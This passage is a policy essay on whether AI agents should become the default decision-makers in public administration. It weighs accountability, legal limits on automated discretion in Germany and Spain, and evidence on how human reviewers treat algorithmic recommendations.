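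The example is a good argument against crude automation, which led the agency to audit the people whose returns were easiest for its software to process. It is weaker evidence that better software would make audits fair. An agency that could examine every return cheaply would still have to choose whom to pursue, and it could use the new system to go after low earners for even smaller sums.

### Does better performance justify the default?

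Bullock, Hammond and Krier define AGI by how well it performs, so its advantage in quality, unlike its advantage in cost, is partly true by definition. They note that models can improve their answers by using more computing power on a question, so a system could match the best officials and still be expensive to run. The definition also assumes that performance can be ranked. Where people disagree about what a programme such as a housing benefit is for, they have no agreed scale for placing anyone at the 90th percentile.

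Even an AI that was better at every task might not be the best choice for every task if its capacity were limited. In an invented example, an agency's AI can process 100 tax returns or 20 family assessments an hour, while an official can process two returns or one assessment. In the time one assessment takes, the AI could process five returns, but the official could process only two. The agency would therefore get more done if the official did assessments and the AI concentrated on returns. This reason for keeping officials disappears if the agency can run as many copies of the AI as it likes for almost nothing, so the case for the default depends on the price of computing as well as on ability.

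In their early 2025 paper, Bullock, Hammond and Krier cited a model that solved 49% of the problems in a software engineering test as a sign of promise. By December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes the paper's premise much harder to dismiss, but software tests are a poor guide to deciding a disability claim. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) argues that the benchmarks for AI agents do not meet government's needs.

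In going from better performance to naming AGI the default, Bullock, Hammond and Krier also leave out much of the 2019 framework. Better scale, cost and quality would meet only two of its five criteria, effectiveness and efficiency. Young and colleagues also asked whether a tool was equitable, manageable and politically feasible, and they counted public legitimacy as part of political feasibility. Bullock, Hammond and Krier do discuss fairness, transparency and accountability, but only as further benefits or concerns after they have named AI the default.

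*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for administrative legitimacy, which it describes as the state's lasting claim to govern through rules and reasons. Suppose an AI agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims and officials wrongly refuse 5%. The agent is more accurate, but if it can't give a claimant a reason she can understand and challenge, she is worse off in a way the error rate doesn't measure.

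Legitimacy can also be a reason to prefer AI to human officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that civil servants have their own careers, beliefs and friendships, and that pay, promotion and discipline only partly keep them to their agency's mission. If developers could align AI with that mission and inspect how it reaches decisions, government might become accountable in ways that are impossible with human staff. The technical methods this requires are still imperfect, so the argument justifies testing AI's accountability but not yet assuming it.

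Governments may adopt AI agents even if they are unsure about all this. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites Bullock, Hammond and Krier for the point that public agencies may have to use AI to keep up with private actors who use it. A tax office whose staff read returns by hand would struggle against companies whose AI agents design new tax structures every week. This pressure would explain why the office adopted AI, but a taxpayer could still reasonably object to how it did so.

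### Accountability, central control and human approval

Bullock, Hammond and Krier think that an agency could answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff. One difficulty they see is that an AI can't be punished the way an official can. Another is that many agencies may use the same underlying model. A fault in a shared model could reach much further than the mistake in the Dutch student finance software, affecting claimants, taxpayers and patients at the same time, while each agency's auditors looked only at their own cases.

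Bullock, Hammond and Krier may worry most about centralized control. They describe one future agency as a single vast AGI system that copies itself as needed, and another in which separate AI agents fill the offices of Weber's hierarchy. The single system would make it especially easy for a few people to direct everything. They warn that such control is the natural result if people can control AGI but governments do not deliberately build ways for many people to shape and check it. They also expect value misalignment and technical inscrutability to persist, but do not explain why they leave out quantification bias and AI exuberance. A government that automates by default because it believes AI is better at everything would seem quite prone to exuberance.

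Their remedy is a hybrid of AI and human administration. In a summary for ARI, a US advocacy group, Bullock proposes requiring software to give reasons for its recommendations and requiring an official to sign off on any high-stakes decision. The sign-off fits poorly with the argument for the default, because if the AI is better than the official at judging a case, the official's approval will not usually make the decision more accurate. It can still give the claimant someone answerable for the decision, provided the official has the time and knowledge to refuse.

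Time alone could seriously constrain human review. Suppose an agency makes a million high-stakes decisions a year and employs 100 officials to approve them, each working 1,600 hours. Each decision would get less than ten minutes, which is enough for an official to check that the file is complete but hardly enough to reconsider a contested disability claim.

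## The case for keeping discretion with people, and the evidence on both sides

McCann, Vredenburgh and Anastasopoulos each give a different account of what a claimant loses when AI decides a case instead of an official, even if the AI is just as accurate. All three wrote after 2019, so the replies below are reconstructions of what the framework's defenders could say, except for one made by the legal scholar Juan Carlos Covilla.

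### Discretion as a duty

McCann, who writes about Canadian administrative law, treats discretion as a duty as well as a power. An applicant has a right to a decision-maker who considers her case with an open mind, on relevant grounds, and forms an opinion about it, though she has no right to a particular result. An official who applies a guideline to every file as if it were a binding rule "fetters" her discretion, meaning she restricts a choice the legislature told her to make. Canadian courts can find a decision unreasonable for this reason.

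McCann argues that an algorithm deciding alone cannot fulfil the duty to exercise discretion. Following fixed instructions fetters the discretion, and adding randomness only makes the results vary, which isn't discretion either. McCann would object even if nobody could tell the algorithm's decisions from a good official's, because no one would have exercised the discretion.

This leaves room for much automation. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays, so software can do the job without loss. Deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle, however, takes judgment. McCann also imagines an animal shelter whose software recommends approving, rejecting or further reviewing each application to adopt a dog. An employee reads the recommendation, looks at the parts of the form the software highlighted and checks the rest for any reason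 to disagree. If she finds none and follows the recommendation, she has still exercised discretion. She might not have if the shelter had made the tool compulsory or set a quota she could meet only by relying on it.

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, disputes the premise that only people can exercise discretion. Deciding which fruit sellers to inspect, for example, depends largely on correlations and predictions, and machine learning can produce results similar to an official's. McCann would answer that similar results don't show that the machine reasons as an official does.

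A defender of the framework could add that officials often fetter their own discretion. Lipsky's overworked judges and police officers relied on shortcuts, and the framework compares AI with officials like them, not with an ideal decision-maker. This weakens the claim that automation deprives people of something they now have. But a legislature that granted discretion may still want agencies to get closer to the ideal.

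McCann's dichotomy between fixed instructions and randomness also fits older software better than it fits language models, which can respond to circumstances nobody listed in advance. On McCann's account, a language model would still lack commitment. Its designers never see the people affected, and front-line staff may leave responsibility to the software, so the agency makes a decision that no one is committed to.

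### An indifferent colleague

Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* that AI in public administration often resembles a street-level bureaucrat more than a neutral source of information, so it makes sense to ask about its moral disposition. In her view, it often acts as an indifferent bureaucrat and can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform.

Suppose 3 of an agency's 30 caseworkers ignore medical excuses for late forms. About one in ten claimants with such an excuse loses out, and a colleague may notice. If a single program handles every file and ignores such excuses, all of these claimants lose out, and applying again won't help them.

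A defender of automation could use the same example to argue the opposite. If 27 of the 30 caseworkers ignore the excuse, a program that accepts it helps nine in ten of the claimants. Uniformity also reduces the element of luck that claimants face when they are assigned a US disability judge. Designers could instruct a language model to look for signs of hardship in every file, which a tired official might not do.

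This reply deals with indifference better than with uniformity, because the designers would still choose one disposition for the whole agency. They could restore some variety by running several models with different instructions, but a claimant's result would again depend on which model happened to get her file.

### Reasons and individual consideration

Anastasopoulos argues from what a democratic government owes its citizens. Algorithmic tools rely on statistical patterns, so they can mishandle unusual cases, obscure who is responsible and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. For example, a model's data might show that people who miss two job centre appointments are usually not looking for work. A claimant who missed both because she was in hospital can fairly demand a decision based on her own conduct and a reason she can dispute.

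Anastasopoulos proposes a selective "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them, so that citizens can still get explanations and appeal decisions. Agencies could standardise some decisions, but people would keep control of those that involve fairness, equity or rights.

The framework's defenders could accept much of this, since Young and colleagues also recommend decision support for less structured tasks. They would disagree about whether better software alone can justify more automation, which the framework allows as AI improves on the five criteria and a boundary based on rights does not. Defenders could also object that Anastasopoulos's test covers too much. Even a parking fine can be unfair, and almost every benefit decision affects someone's rights, so an agency would need a narrower test to know which decisions it may standardise.

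### The legal boundary in Germany and Spain

German law sets a boundary of this kind. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as Covilla described it in 2024, permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

Covilla gives the example of a health inspector at a fruit shop who must judge whether the fruit is rotten, a word that the law doesn't define. If it is, she must choose between closing the shop, imposing a fine and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. Her choice of penalty is discretion in the German sense. Any leeway she has in judging whether the fruit is rotten, and so whether the conditions for acting exist, is a margin of assessment, which German law recognises only in specific cases.

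Spain is more permissive. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 sets conditions and safeguards for automated administrative action but doesn't mention discretionary decisions, and Covilla concludes that agencies may automate them. Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authorisation and specific safeguards when they do. Some Spanish scholars want a complete ban. Estonia drafted a law that would have taken a middle course, letting expert systems make discretionary decisions by choosing among options listed in internal guidelines, but shelved it for political reasons.

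Bullock, Hammond and Krier propose making AI agents the default, which would conflict with section 35a if those agents issued discretionary decisions on their own. The German legislature could resolve the conflict by eliminating discretion from the decisions involved, as the Dutch legislature did for speeding fines. An agency might also try to avoid the ban by having an official approve every recommendation, because section 35a covers only fully automated decisions. The law's protection of citizens would then depend on what that official actually does.

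### Does discretion disappear or move?

Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion among levels of government, professional roles and citizens. For instance, generative AI lets officials without technical training analyse data by asking questions in ordinary language, which may give them more room for informed judgment. The paper is mainly conceptual, with some illustrative cases, so it explains how discretion could move without measuring how often it does.

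*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviews 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. It covers only open-access case studies in English, found through a single database, Scopus. Ten of the 21 come from Sweden or the Netherlands.

| Sector | Studies | What happened to officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | It shrank, often to exceptional cases |
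| Employment services | 4 | It shrank the most, and much of it moved to policymakers and designers |
| Permits, inspections and similar administration | 2 | AI supported it but also reduced it somewhat |
| Courts | 1 | AI supported it but also reduced it somewhat |
| Policing | 1 | It continued largely as before |

Putri and Syahrina attribute these differences to how standardised the decisions already were, which fits Bullock's view that the effect depends on the task. The evidence is much stronger for welfare than for the courts or the police. The only policing study is of a Dutch system that supports national security advice, so we can learn little from it about a patrol officer's discretion at a domestic dispute.

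In Poland's employment service, caseworkers could overrule the category that software assigned to a job seeker, but did so in fewer than 4% of cases. Most of the discretion had moved to the policymakers who designed the categories and scoring rules. The policymakers included criteria that were not in the legislation, such as a job seeker's willingness to commute long distances.

Discretion can also move to people outside the agency. In some Swedish and British welfare systems, employers and landlords supply data that automatically affect a claimant's case, though they may not see themselves as making decisions about her. Caseworkers in a US child welfare agency, like the Boston housing staff, found a way around a system meant to restrict their choices. They changed the scores they entered into an algorithm to increase payments to foster carers.

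These cases support Goldsmith and Yang's claim that discretion moves, but they don't answer McCann. The Polish policymakers made their choices before any particular job seeker came in, so they could not consider her circumstances. An agency may have as much discretion as before while the claimant meets nobody who can use it on her behalf.

Official records may not show how much discretion remains. Goldsmith and Yang cite research on a Dutch subsidy programme whose computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An entry from a worker who had thought hard about a case before reaching the usual result could look the same as one from a colleague who had barely read the file.

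### Do human reviewers supply the missing judgment?

A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. Caseworkers overruled fewer than 40 of every 1,000 choices the Polish software made. If the software had put 100 of every 1,000 job seekers in the wrong category, an invented figure, more than 60 errors would have remained even if every override was correct. If it had made only 20 errors per 1,000, the same override rate could have been enough to fix them all.

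Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can plant recommendations they know to be wrong. Many test for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The participants weren't officials deciding cases, but an official may face the same temptation if she can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

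However, reviewers do not always defer to a machine. In two older experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they tended to follow predictions of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

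Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found something similar with working officials. They showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

An officer like this can use good intuition to stop a bad recommendation, but she may also reject a recommendation that would have corrected a bad intuition. The centaur model would therefore preserve human judgment along with some of the bias and inconsistency that led Young and colleagues to consider AI. The result also complicates the framework, because an agency that recommends decision support can't predict how well it will work from the AI's accuracy alone and has to test the official and the tool together.

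A person and an algorithm together sometimes do worse than the person alone. Putri and Syahrina describe a court study in which paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision in 67% of cases without an algorithmic system and 48% with it. The judges still made the final decisions, and agreeing with a judge doesn't prove a decision correct. Even so, the drop shows that adding a person to a system doesn't necessarily improve it.

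A reviewer's attitude to AI may affect how carefully she checks it, as the annotation experiment suggests. In *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government*, Kyoung-Cheol Kim (2024) examined such attitudes using data that Bullock and Young had shared with him. The data came from a 2019 experiment with 1,200 full-time workers in Taiwan, half of them in the public sector. In each of 12 rounds, participants judged whether two images showed the same person. Before confirming their answers, the treatment group saw a prediction that appeared to come from AI but came from a conventional program. Before and after the exercise, all participants rated how far they agreed with using AI for eight kinds of work.

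Public employees' average rating rose by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, while private employees' ratings hardly changed. But the rise was only 0.03 points larger among public employees who had seen the predictions than among those who had not, with a standard error of 0.12. Direct experience of the tool therefore made no detectable difference to how their attitudes changed.

Kim also analysed whether participants would use AI if their own institution introduced it. The researchers had randomly told them that AI was good for an organisation's performance, that it was bad, or nothing about its effect. They had also randomly made either the participant or a supervisor responsible for the task. The information about performance had no significant effect in either sector. Kim concludes that negative information makes private employees less willing than public ones to use AI, but these results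 do little to support that.

Participants who were responsible for the task were more willing to use AI than those whose supervisors were responsible. If officials react the same way at work, making them personally answerable for a decision, as Bullock's sign-off proposal would, won't necessarily make them more wary of the software. But the experiment didn't measure how well a responsible official would check the software's output.

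None of these experiments had officials decide real cases with a current language model. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2025 study by Law and Varanasi, who found that workers in several sectors had taken on verifying or overriding the output of generative AI. Checking this output may be harder than checking a risk score, since a language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer. An agency could test its own staff by mixing files with deliberately wrong recommendations into their normal work and counting how many they catch.

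### What Canada discloses about its systems

The public would need to know about such tests, or at least how officials use the tools, to judge whether human review works. In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first federal register of AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so their effects depend heavily on how staff use them.

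Das and colleagues found that the register's entries treat uncertainty unevenly. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, while others emphasise its reliability. One of the latter covers a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers, even though poor images and new kinds of fraud can cause errors. Many entries don't mention errors or limitations, and few explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

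There is similarly little information about human discretion. According to the entry for one border security tool, officers make the final decisions. Another border system, Fuzzy Search, uses 28 banks of personal data to rank matches and flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or requires an officer to check further.

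Das and colleagues studied what the government wrote about its systems, not how officials use them, so a gap in the register doesn't show that officers accept every flag. But it does keep outsiders from learning how often officers reject flags and how often they are right to do so. Without both figures, outsiders can't judge whether border officers are exercising discretion or merely acting on the software's results.
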